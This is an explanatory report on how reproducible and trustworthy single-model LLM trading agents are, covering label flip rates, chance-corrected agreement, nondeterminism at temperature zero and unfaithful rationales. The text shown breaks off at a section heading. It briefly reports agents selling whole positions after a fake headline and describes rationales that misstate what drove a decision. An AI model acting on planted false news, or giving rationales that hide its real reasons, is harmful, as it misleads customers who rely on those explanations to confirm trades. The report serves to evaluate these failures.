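# Reliability of single-model LLM trading agents: reproducible labels, true rationales and how to test them

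## What is a single-model trading agent, and what would count as reliable?

A trading agent is a program that takes in information about a market and decides what to buy or sell without a person choosing each trade. Older agents follow fixed rules or act on a statistical model's output, such as a predicted return. In about 2022, researchers began building agents with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a single-model trading agent, one LLM reads prices and news and makes the decision, and no second model checks it. The decision is a label (buy, sell or hold), and it usually comes with a rationale, a few sentences that the model gives as its reason.

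The rationale is a large part of a trading agent's appeal. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, contrasts language-model agents with older predictors that return a forecast without a chain of reasoning. But a customer who reads "buy, because revenue grew 4%" will tend to assume that revenue did grow 4%, that the agent chose the label "buy" because of that growth, and that it would give the same label tomorrow if the facts were the same. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

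### One decision from start to finish

Halden Tools is an invented company, used here as an example. After the market closes, a script collects the day's data and writes them into a prompt, the text the model receives. The last two rows of the table are the model's reply.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Manage this small portfolio. Answer buy, sell or hold, and give a reason. |
| Prices | Last five closes: $41.20, $41.90, $42.60, $43.10, $44.00 |
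| Indicator | 14-day relative strength index: 71 |
| News | Halden Tools reports quarterly revenue of $310 million, up 4% on the year; forecast unchanged |
| Position | 200 shares and $5,000 in cash |
| Label | Buy |
| Rationale | Revenue grew 4% and the share has closed higher four days running. Momentum favours a further rise. |

The relative strength index runs from 0 to 100 and measures how one-sided recent price moves have been. Many traders treat a reading above 70 as a sign that a share has risen too fast. So the prompt contains reasons both for and against buying, as most real prompts do.

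The model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word or number. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the model takes the lengthened text as its input for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With scores s and temperature T, the probability of token i is

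p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose that when the model is about to output the label, buy has a score of 2.0, hold 1.6 and sell 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 55%, 37% and 8%, and two calls would disagree more than half the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are about 68%, 31% and 1%, and two calls would disagree about 44% of the time. At zero, the formula no longer applies and the software always picks the token with the highest score, which here is buy. A run is one complete execution of the agent, either on one decision or over a whole test period. Every run at zero should be identical, though commercial models can vary even then.

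A program then has to find the label in the text. Searching for the word "sell" is risky, since a reply such as "no reason to sell, so hold" contains it. Most builders therefore ask for a fixed format with named fields. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) prints a full decision in this format from a simulated stock market. A one-sentence instruction makes the agent a speculator, and a second prompt gives it the last price ($29.00), the queue of waiting orders, its holdings of 10,000 shares, an expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%. The agent values the share at $1.40 / 0.05 = $28, predicts a price of $29 in the next round, and offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or more. Software checks that every field has the right type and that the agent owns enough shares, then passes the order to the market.

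Those checks cover the order's form and the agent's funds, but not the model's argument. The argument here has a gap, because the model forecasts that the price will stay near $29, so its order to sell at $29.50 would probably not fill. Another 5,400 shares were already on offer at that price or lower. The decision is therefore labelled "sell" even though it would probably not lead to a trade.

The sequence of the fields matters too. In Lopez-Lira's format, the valuation comes before the trade order and the general explanation comes after it. Because the model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot have produced the trade order. Reasoning written before the label can shape it, but then one different word early in the text may also change the label.

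### Four properties that can fail separately

Reproducibility means getting the same label again from the same model, input and settings. Suppose ten calls on the Halden prompt return buy seven times and hold three times, and the hold replies cite the index at 71. The label is not reproducible, even though the facts in both kinds of rationale are true and each rationale may well give the real reason for its label.

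An agent is consistent if its label stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as wording. For example, a model might return buy on every call when the prompt gives prices before news, and hold on every call when the news comes first. That model is perfectly reproducible on each prompt but inconsistent between them. An agent can also be consistent without being reproducible, as when repeated calls split seven to three between two labels and the split stays the same under every rewording. Measuring consistency therefore requires first knowing how often the label changes across repeated calls with the same prompt.

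A rationale can be false even when the agent is stable and states its real reason. For example, the model might misread 4% as 14% in every run and under every wording, buy because of the 14%, and say so. A hallucinated rationale is one that contains a fact, figure or event that is false or that the inputs do not support. A claim can be false even when the inputs support it, as when a rationale repeats a fake headline. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models such a headline about a share they held, and all three sold the whole position.

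Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what actually produced the label. Suppose the Halden rationale mentions only the revenue growth, which is true, and the label is buy every time. If someone edits the news so that revenue fell by 4%, the label is still buy, but if they edit the prices so that the share has been falling, it changes to sell. The decision depended on the prices, but the rationale cited revenue. Detecting this requires an experiment on the input, because fact-checking would find no error. A rationale can also be partly faithful. In the case where the order of the paragraphs changed the label, a rationale that cited the index was accurate but omitted the layout of the prompt, which also affected the result.

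The re-run flip rate is one of two numbers that describe reproducibility. It is the share of decisions whose label changes when the user calls the model again without changing anything. The rate depends on how many calls the tester makes, so it means little unless that number is reported too. If a model returns buy with 90% probability and hold with 10%, two calls disagree 18% of the time, while ten calls contain at least one disagreement about 65% of the time.

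The other number is chance-corrected agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected by luck given the shares of buy, sell and hold. With observed agreement A and chance agreement C, it is (A − C) / (1 − C). Suppose an agent returns hold on 80% of days, buy on 10% and sell on 10%. Two runs that picked labels at random in those proportions would match on 66% of days (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). If the agent's real runs match on 83% of days, the flip rate is 17%, but the corrected agreement is only (0.83 − 0.66) / 0.34 = 0.5. On the days when the agent might trade, its label flips a good deal more often than 17% of the time.

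An unreliable agent can also easily look stable. A program that always answers "hold" has a flip rate of zero, however the prompt is worded. Lopez-Lira includes such traders in his market as a benchmark. An agent's label should change when something relevant changes. He tested for this by varying the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's fundamental value over repeated trials, with all else fixed. Agents with value-investor instructions tended to buy below fundamental value and sell above it, as they should.

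### Why profit is a different question

None of the four properties makes a call profitable. The Halden agent could return buy on every run and under every wording, with a true and faithful rationale, and the share could still fall the next morning. If the agent reads momentum badly, being reproducible means it will make the same bad decision every time. Similarly, Lopez-Lira's agents followed the strategy in their instructions even when it lost them money.

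Profit is equally weak as evidence of reliability. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, had Anthropic's Claude trade $100,000 of pretend money. After an unimpressive first week and much tuning, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, with falls of as much as 22% along the way. Nesler said anybody could do that with luck on options. One month of results from one agent doesn't show what a second run over the same days would have earned.

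Most published tests use a backtest, a simulation of a trading strategy on past market data. The tester steps through a period such as 2024 one day at a time, gives the agent only what was public by that day, records its labels and adds up what the trades would have made after costs. The method fails if the agent has information from after the decision date, a problem called look-ahead leakage. This information can enter through the prompt, as when a database holds a revenue figure that the company corrected months later. Language models, unlike fixed trading rules, can also bring it in from their training text. A model whose training text runs into 2026 may have seen how a company's shares did in 2024, and may base its label on that while citing momentum in its rationale. To counter this, the tester can use a blinded input, with company names, dates and other identifying details removed.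 An agent that does well on "Halden Tools, March 2024" but badly on the same data labelled "Company A, day 57" was probably relying on something other than the figures it was given.

### One model or several roles

Many academic systems split the work among several agents. In the role-based designs that Wang and Saxena examine, separate agents act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. An analyst agent might summarise Halden's results, a researcher might argue against buying, and a manager would weigh the two before a trader places the order. Some designs add a risk manager that can block or shrink the trade. Each agent is a call to a language model with its own instructions. The calls may all go to the same underlying model, so adding a role does not necessarily add an independent judgement.

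The single-model design has none of these stages. A model that lists points for and against within its own reply still counts as one model, since nothing outside that reply can overrule it. A diagram of roles doesn't prove that the checks exist, either. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven academic schemes and found that four lacked a component described in their paper or documentation. QuantAgent, for example, lacked its risk agent. Extra roles also may not make the label more stable, so their effect has to be tested.

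### Who uses them in 2026

Xia and colleagues count 80 systems, up to the end of September 2026, that issue tradable actions and are tested in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Wang and Saxena report that the most widely used academic design has over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. However, none of the seven academic code releases they audited includes code to execute an order.

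Retail brokers now let customers trade through AI agents. The US broker Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own agents to a dedicated account and let them place orders without the customer's input on each one. The company warned that agents can make errors and act on incomplete or outdated information. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, The Information reported. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives the company's late-September figure as over 150,000 customers, about half a percent of its roughly 29 million. That week, Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app, where the customer picks one model from OpenAI or Anthropic. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

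Robinhood's agentic accounts hold little money so far. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the third-quarter earnings call that they held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per customer with an agent, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Roberts writes that agents are transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the 30 million as tool queries, which would include requests for data as well as orders. TradingPedia's description is much more likely to be right, since 30 million trades would mean about 200 a day for every customer with an agent.

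The number of these accounts that run on a single model is unknown. Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the outside agents that customers connect, and some may be role-based systems. The in-app version looks closer to the single-model design, because the safeguards Roberts lists are a separate account, limits on trade size and customer confirmation of the order. He describes confirmation as optional, whereas Parkiet's *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, a Polish newspaper report, says it is on by default and can be turned off. A customer who confirms each order may have little to go on except the rationale, so a false or unfaithful rationale can defeat the check. With confirmation off, whichever label the model returns on that run becomes the trade.

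## How often does the same input produce a different label?

In daily trading decisions, the same input often produces a different label. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six commercial models trade Bitcoin through 2025 and ran each model five times with the same settings. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest by this measure, but its five runs did not all return the same label on about 40% of days. Gemini 3 Pro's five runs disagreed on about 96% of days. Both figures come from runs at a temperature of zero, where every run should be identical.

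Language models are much steadier on some other financial tasks. When GPT-5.4 was asked three times how optimistic a finance chief would be about the economy on a scale of 0 to 100, its answers were typically two or three points apart. So a flip rate measured on one task does little to predict the rate on another, and even within the Bitcoin experiment the rate depends heavily on the counting method.

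### The Bitcoin experiment

The experiment is in an appendix to a paper from KDD, a data-mining conference held in August 2026. The researchers propose that models write trading rules in code instead of issuing labels, so they had a reason to look for unstable labels.

Each day the model received Bitcoin's prices and trading volume for the past 30 days and common indicators such as moving averages and the relative strength index. It had to answer with one word: buy, hold or sell. "Buy" put all available cash into Bitcoin, "sell" turned all the Bitcoin back into cash, and "hold" changed nothing. Trading cost nothing, and the agent could not borrow or bet on a fall in the price. Zhang and colleagues ran each model five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7, for 60 runs in all. They chose 2025, the most recent year available, to lower the chance that the models had seen its prices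 in training.

Agreement in the table is the reported average across pairs of runs, except for Gemini 3 Pro, where it is the reported range across pairs. A day counts as a disagreement unless all five runs returned the same label. A dash means no figure was reported.

| Model | Agreement at 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Days with disagreement at 0 | Days with disagreement at 0.7 | Returns at 0 | Returns at 0.7 |
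|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.6% | 39.9% | 40.3% | −20% to +5% | −15% to +10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% | 85.9% | −40% to +10% | −30% to −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 70.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% | −30% to +10% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 77.6% | −40% to −10% | −40% to +20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% to 48% | 32% to 41% | 95.7% | – | about −50% to near 0 | – |

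The reported returns are round figures and not always consistent. DeepSeek's best run at temperature zero is given as +10% in one passage and +40% in another. The overall picture doesn't depend on such details. For every model with figures, the best and worst runs differed by at least 20 percentage points in the year's return, with the same settings and prices.

Lowering the temperature to zero made DeepSeek's labels much more repeatable but had almost no effect on GPT-5.2's. Grok's runs disagreed with each other on more days at zero than at 0.7, the opposite of what one would expect. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the test used five runs per setting and a single year of prices.

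Zhang and colleagues also combined the five runs at each temperature into one sequence of labels and compared the two sequences, which matched on 93% of days for GPT-5.2 and 55% for Gemini 3 Pro. Two single Gemini 3 Pro runs at the same temperature matched less often than that, so most of the model's variation seems to occur regardless of temperature. The researchers suspect it comes from how the models' hardware and software carry out the calculation.

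### What the agreement figures measure

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that return the same label. Five runs form ten pairs. If n_k of n runs return label k on a given day, the agreement for that day is

Σ_k n_k (n_k − 1) / (n (n − 1))

and the overall figure is the average across days. One minus pairwise agreement is the re-run flip rate for two calls. The share of days on which five runs are not unanimous is the flip rate for five calls, which is always at least as high. Five runs can split in only five ways:

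| Split of the five runs | Pairs that agree | Runs returning the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 4–1 | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| 3–2 | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| 3–1–1 | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| 2–2–1 | 2 of 10 | 40% |

Some of the published figures in the table are inconsistent with each other. When the runs disagree at all, at most 60% of pairs can match. GPT-5.2's runs disagreed on 39.9% of days, so its pairwise agreement can be at most 60.1% + 0.6 × 39.9%, or 84.0%, but Zhang and colleagues report 88.2%. Four models have both figures at both temperatures, and in seven of these eight cases the reported agreement is higher than the disagreement figure allows. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0.7.

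The most likely explanation is that most of the "pairwise" averages are the share of runs that returned the day's most common label. That would fit all eight cases and would also explain why two of Gemini 3 Pro's figures look incompatible. Its pairwise agreement at temperature zero is 36% to 48%, but its "step-wise agreement", described as a similarity of labels across all five runs, averages 61.4%. A day that splits 3–2 scores 40% on the first measure and 60% on the second, so both figures can be right.

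If so, the table above overstates how much less repeatable Gemini 3 Pro was than the other models. On the most-common-label measure, it scored 61.4% against GPT-5.2's 88.2%. It was still the least repeatable of the six by a wide margin.

The same reading allows an estimate of the true pairwise agreement. At temperature zero, GPT-5.2's runs fell short of unanimity by 11.8% on average, all of it from the 39.9% of days with disagreement. On those days, therefore, about 70% of runs returned the most common label, as they would with an even mix of 4–1 and 3–2 splits. Such a mix has pairwise agreement of about 50%, or a little less if some days split three ways. Adding the unanimous days gives 78% to 80% overall. The same method gives 70% to 73% for DeepSeek, 62% to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55% to 58% for Grok. Two calls to GPT-5.2 would then return different labels on about one day in five,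 and two calls to Grok on more than two days in five.

These are estimates, and only the raw labels could confirm or refute them. But the 84% ceiling for GPT-5.2 holds under any explanation, as long as the paper's count of days with disagreement is correct.

### How much of the agreement is luck?

For two runs, the chance-corrected agreement introduced earlier usually takes the form of Cohen's kappa, which works out chance agreement C from each run's own shares of buy, sell and hold. If the first run returns label k with share p_k and the second with share q_k, then

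C = Σ_k p_k q_k

Kappa is 1 when the runs always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 held on more than 80% of days and split the rest fairly evenly between buying and selling. Approximating these shares as 80%, 10% and 10% gives a chance agreement of 0.66, as in the earlier example. Taking the reported 88.2% agreement at face value, kappa is (0.882 − 0.66) / 0.34, or about 0.65. Grok held on 55% to 60% of days and bought and sold on about 20% each. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, chance agreement is 0.44, and the reported 75.7% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57. Much of GPT-5.2's 12-point lead in raw agreement therefore comes from holding more often.

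Both kappas are probably too high, because the formula requires true pairwise agreement. That agreement is at most 84.0% for GPT-5.2 and 64.6% for Grok, which limits kappa to about 0.53 and 0.37. The estimates above give a kappa of about 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and a little over 0.2 for Grok. Kappa also depends on the assumed shares. If GPT-5.2 held on 85% of days and its runs agreed on 80%, its kappa would be only about 0.25.

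A kappa of 0.4 can mean that a second run repeats only half of the first run's trades. For example, two runs might each hold on 80% of days, buy or sell on the other 20%, and give the same label on 80% of days. If every disagreement is between a trade and a hold, the first run trades while the second holds on 10% of days, which is half of the first run's trading days. If some disagreements are between buy and sell, the second run repeats fewer than half of the first run's trades.

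The paper reports that hold was Gemini 3 Pro's dominant label but doesn't give its share. If half of the labels were hold, with buy and sell at a quarter each, two runs would agree 37.5% of the time by chance. The model's pairwise agreement at temperature zero was between 36% and 48%, so its labels may have been barely more reproducible than random draws in fixed proportions.

### Did every run see the same input?

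A flip rate is only meaningful if every run received the same input. On the first day of the Bitcoin test, the inputs matched because every run started from cash with the same prices. If the prompt told the model what it currently held, the inputs would no longer match after the first day on which one run bought and another did not. Some of the later disagreement would then be a sensible response to different holdings.

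Zhang and colleagues list prices, volumes and indicators as the inputs, but not the current position. They argue that the models are unstable partly because each decision starts from a fresh snapshot, with no memory of earlier trades. Taken literally, this description means that all runs received the same inputs on any given day, so every disagreement between runs was a different label for the same input.

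However, the paper also says that one divergent action early on can lead to different later decisions. That could not happen if the prompt held only market data, because the model would not see its earlier trades, and they could affect only later returns. The paper reports that Gemini 3 Flash's runs tended to agree less as the year went on, and attributes this to small early differences that built up. This would make sense if the prompt included the position or past trades, but prices later in the year may also have been harder to predict. The paper also mentions prompts that contained past actions or a minimum holding period, and says they did not fully stop the models from buying and selling in quick succession.

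The disagreement figures may combine two effects: the model giving different labels for the same input, and runs receiving different inputs because their earlier choices left them with different positions. A cleaner test would give every run the same recorded position each day, regardless of what that run chose the day before, and compare only the labels.

Under the experiment's rules, two runs in the same position can also return different labels without trading differently. "Buy" has the same effect as "hold" when an agent is already fully invested, and "sell" has the same effect as "hold" when it has only cash. A count of label flips therefore overstates how often the runs' behaviour diverged. Some of the disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro's runs were probably of this kind, but many led to different trades, since one run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even.

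### How one missed trade separates two runs

A difference on a single day can also matter far more than the agreement rate suggests. Suppose two runs trade Halden Tools, the invented company from the first section, under the all-or-nothing rules of the Bitcoin test. Each starts with $10,000 in cash. On the first day, run A buys and run B holds. After that, they return the same label every day.

| Day | Share price | Run A | Run B | Value of A | Value of B |
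|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | Buy | Hold | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $48 | Sell | Sell | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 | $50 | Buy | Buy | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $45 | Hold | Hold | $10,800 | $9,000 |

On the days not shown, both runs hold. The labels match on nine days out of ten, yet run A ends with a gain of 8% and run B with a loss of 10%. Run B's "sell" on day 6 does nothing, because it never bought. From day 6 on, the two runs hold the same position and earn the same percentage return, so run A stays 20% ahead. If the price had fallen between day 1 and day 6, run B would have finished ahead because it missed the trade.

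The gap between two such runs depends only on the days when one was invested and the other was not. The ratio of run A's final value to run B's equals the growth of the price over the days when only A was invested, divided by its growth over the days when only B was. Bitcoin can move by several percent in a day, so a few weeks of days when only one run is invested are enough to produce very different results. This helps explain how DeepSeek's runs at temperature zero could end anywhere from a 40% loss to a 10% gain even though most of their labels matched.

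If the prompt does state the position, that could narrow or widen the gap between the runs on day 2. Run A's prompt would show 250 shares and run B's would show $10,000 in cash. In run B, the model might buy a day late, which would close most of the gap. It might also reason that the rise had already happened and stay out, which would widen the gap.

### Where repeated calls give the same answer

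The strongest evidence of stability comes from a forecasting task. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) took 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025 from a quarterly survey in which US chief financial officers rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100. They asked GPT-5.4 to play each executive on the date of the survey, making three identical calls for each answer, 18,225 in total.

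About 96% of the variance in the scores came from differences between survey responses, and about 4% from differences between calls with the same prompt. The three scores for each prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.22 points. Averaging them cut the noise to 1.5% of the variance, and the rest of the analysis used these averages. The model could search the web, so some of the remaining noise may come from different search results.

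Part of this stability came from the prompt, which left the model little room to vary when an executive had answered before. It listed up to 12 of the executive's past answers, along with the model's earlier forecasts for the same person, and told the model to treat the past answers as a strong guide. In the paper's sample prompt, the executive's last three answers are 55, 58 and 60, and the model's earlier forecasts are all within about a point of them.

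The 96% also depends on how varied the sample is. The sample covers booms and crises over more than two decades, and the more the cases differ, the smaller the noise looks by comparison. For executives with no earlier answers, the model's scores within the same quarter had only about one-fourth the spread of the human answers, or roughly four points. If the noise was about two points for this group too, it was about half as large as that spread.

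A trading agent would also have to turn such a score into a label, and a small amount of noise could then change the label. Suppose an agent buys when the optimism score is above 60 and sells otherwise. An executive who scores around 75 gets the same label on every call, while one who scores around 60 gets each label about half the time. If both the scores and the noise follow bell curves with the spreads that Graham and colleagues report, two calls would give different labels in about 6% to 9% of cases. The lower figure uses the average spread of 2.22 points, and the higher one uses the 3.4 points that the 96% implies. These labels would be far more consistent than the Bitcoin agents' labels, but less consistent than the 96% figure suggests.

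### Same direction, different traders

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, studied agents that do place orders. Each simulated market had 15 agents, five running on each of three small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Every agent had some cash, a few shares and a mandate such as steady income or capital preservation. In the sixth round, news arrived that the company was issuing new shares, which would relieve its funding problems but increase the share count by about 30%.

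This announcement was run in four batches with the same starting conditions and without fixing the models' random draws. In each batch, every model had 150 chances to trade in the announcement round. Across the four batches, the Mistral agents placed 158 orders, all of them to buy, and the Qwen agents placed 267, all of them to sell. The number of orders per batch also varied little, from 36 to 41 for Mistral and from 65 to 68 for Qwen. The Llama agents were less consistent, placing 5 buy orders and 14 sell orders in one batch, and 15 and 12 in another.

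So two of the three models repeated their direction every time they traded. But both held in most cases, and the totals do not show whether the same agents traded in each batch. In each of two batches, 41 Mistral agents bought. They could have been the same 41 agents both times or 82 different ones, so between 45% and 100% of individual agents' labels could have matched. The agents' prompts included their cash and shares, which could differ between batches after five rounds of trading, so the inputs were not strictly identical.

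A repeated direction also doesn't mean that a model interpreted the news correctly, since Mistral and Qwen reached opposite conclusions from the same announcement. The direction also depended on how the announcement was written. When Li and Bandyopadhyay removed the interpretation and kept the facts, Qwen's agents traded only twice in 150 chances, buying both times.

A later experiment in the same work shows that a researcher who controls the machine can get exact repeats. It fixed the software version, the sampling settings and the random seed of every call, and sent 1,440 prompts through the same computing cluster three times. Every response was identical on each pass, even when the order of the runs changed. Yet only 45.6% of these responses matched those the same model files had produced on a different machine. That figure counts complete responses, including the price, quantity and reason,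 so the labels alone may have matched more often. Customers of a commercial model can't choose the machine. The vendor can also change the model behind a name without notice, so Graham and colleagues warn that their prompts would probably give different numbers later.

### What makes a task stable

Repeated calls agree best when the input strongly favours one answer. In an early example, *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues at JPMorgan gave three models sentences from company filings. The models had to choose from a short list the relation between two highlighted items, such as a company and the date it was formed. The researchers ran each model twice at the same settings. None reproduced its answers exactly, but the two large models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, came close. The sentence usually contains the information needed to answer, so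 it tends to favour one option strongly.

A day of Bitcoin prices rarely points clearly to one label. The indicators often conflict, and a reasonable trader could defend more than one choice. When the model gives two labels nearly the same score, a tiny disturbance is enough to change its output. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that prices and indicators move smoothly, but the agent has to jump between three labels and does not usually wait for a clear signal. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it, for example by checking whether the flips cluster on days with mixed signals.

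Clear instructions can also make an agent's decisions more predictable. In the first of Li and Bandyopadhyay's four batches, Mistral agents with a mandate to preserve capital had 51 chances to trade on the announcement and never did. Those with a mandate to trade opportunistically did so in 26 of 41 cases, so their decision on any given call was hard to predict.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differed greatly on the same prompts, so the task is not the whole explanation. The studies also used different models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Separating the two would require testing one model on both kinds of task with the same measure of agreement.

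Even a low flip rate makes two long runs unlikely to match completely. If two calls had a 1% chance of returning different labels each day, far lower than any estimate from the Bitcoin test, two 365-day runs would return the same labels throughout only about 2.5% of the time, assuming flips on different days are independent.

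## Why do identical inputs produce different labels?

The simplest cause is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. When only buy and hold are in contention, softmax, the formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities, depends only on the temperature and on d, buy's lead over hold:

p(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose a model is choosing between buy and hold, and the logit for buy is higher by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities are about 54% for buy and 46% for hold, so two calls with the same input disagree almost half the time. If buy leads by 2 on another day, its probability at the same temperature is about 95%, and two calls disagree only about 10% of the time. Even at a temperature of 0.1, two calls would still disagree about 39% of the time when buy leads by only 0.1.

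An agent that reasons before giving its label makes a random draw for every token of that reasoning. If the reasoning runs to 200 tokens and each has a 0.5% chance of differing on a second call, about 63% of pairs of calls will differ somewhere. Many of these differences are harmless, such as "climbed" instead of "rose", but some change the argument. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The same seed then gives the same tokens at any temperature, provided the model's token scores are also the same.

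### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random draw, but its scores can still vary. It computes each score by adding up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

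*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, examined why the order changes. Generating text normally involves no step whose result depends on which of a graphics chip's parallel cores finishes first, so the common explanation that the chip adds up their results in whatever order they finish does not normally apply. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical.

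The order of addition changes with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum between several cores and then combines the partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can't see or control.

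Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so fewer than 8% of pairs of replies were identical. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

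The company then rewrote the calculations so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size, a method called batch-invariant inference. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The method is slower, although the company had not fully optimised its code. A smaller model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with this method, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software.

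More precise arithmetic also helps because it makes rounding errors smaller, so they can change the chosen token only when the top scores are closer together. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of precision. They propose storing a model's weights in 16 bits but doing all calculations in 32. Anyone running an open model can adopt either method, but customers of a commercial service depend on the vendor to do so.

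Zhang and colleagues suggest mixture-of-experts routing as another possible cause of the disagreements in their Bitcoin test, though they did not test it. Many large models contain specialised subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which may change the result much more than the rounding alone. However, Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its replies were identical once the sums ran in a fixed order, so routing may have amplified the variation in that test but did not create any.

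### How one word changes the label

Suppose the agent deciding on Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier examples, runs at temperature zero and reasons before it answers. In two calls, its reasoning begins "The share has closed higher four days running". The words "and" and "but" are almost equally probable as the next word. "And" comes out slightly more probable on a busy server, and "but" on a quiet one.

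If the model writes "and", it continues with the growth in revenue, and buy leads hold by 3 points when it reaches the label. If it writes "but", it continues with the relative strength index of 71, and hold leads buy by 3 points. Anyone who checked the final scores or read only one of the rationales would see a firm decision, even though it depended on which of the two words the model wrote.

The Bitcoin agents had to answer with a single word, so their visible output contained no reasoning that could diverge between runs. If the models answered directly at temperature zero, a rounding difference could change the label only on days when two labels were almost tied. Even for GPT-5.2, the steadiest model, such ties would have had to occur on about 40% of days, which seems high. The disagreements would be easier to explain if the models reasoned in hidden text before answering, as Gemini 3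 Pro, the least repeatable of the six, does.

### Are smaller models more repeatable?

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models at IBM on three financial tasks, none of them a trading decision. The models answered questions about three US banks' annual reports, wrote short client summaries in a fixed format, and turned plain-English questions into database queries. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times and counted a run as consistent only if its full text matched exactly. The table shows the share of consistent runs.

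| Model | Where it ran | Annual reports, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 | Client summary, temperature 0 | Database query, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Local machine | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | IBM cloud | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IBM cloud | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM cloud | 56% | 25% | 88% | 100% |
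| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco's data don't support their general conclusion that very large models are inherently less repeatable. They recommend models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, but the five models in their data differ in maker and design as well as size, and the worst result comes from a single model. Granite's perfect score shows that IBM's cloud can return identical text, but not that it ran every model in the same way. The Feynman test is stronger evidence against their conclusion, because a model with 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, produced identical output every time once its arithmetic ran in a fixed order.

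Small models can also reach different decisions on the same input. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave agents two invented office tasks, deciding what to do about a suspicious transaction and handling an error in financial data. Qwen 2.5 7B ran eight times per case on a local machine, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. It reached the same decision every time in all 50 transaction cases, but in only 47 of the 50 data-error cases.

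In the 2025 study, consistency also depended heavily on the type of task. At a temperature of 0.2, every model except GPT-OSS-120B still wrote identical database queries on all 16 runs, but their answers about the annual reports matched in only 25% to 88% of runs. A simple query can usually be written in only a few sensible ways, so near-ties should be rarer than in free text.

Because these figures compare full texts, GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% says little about how often it would change a trading label.

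### Changes outside the prompt

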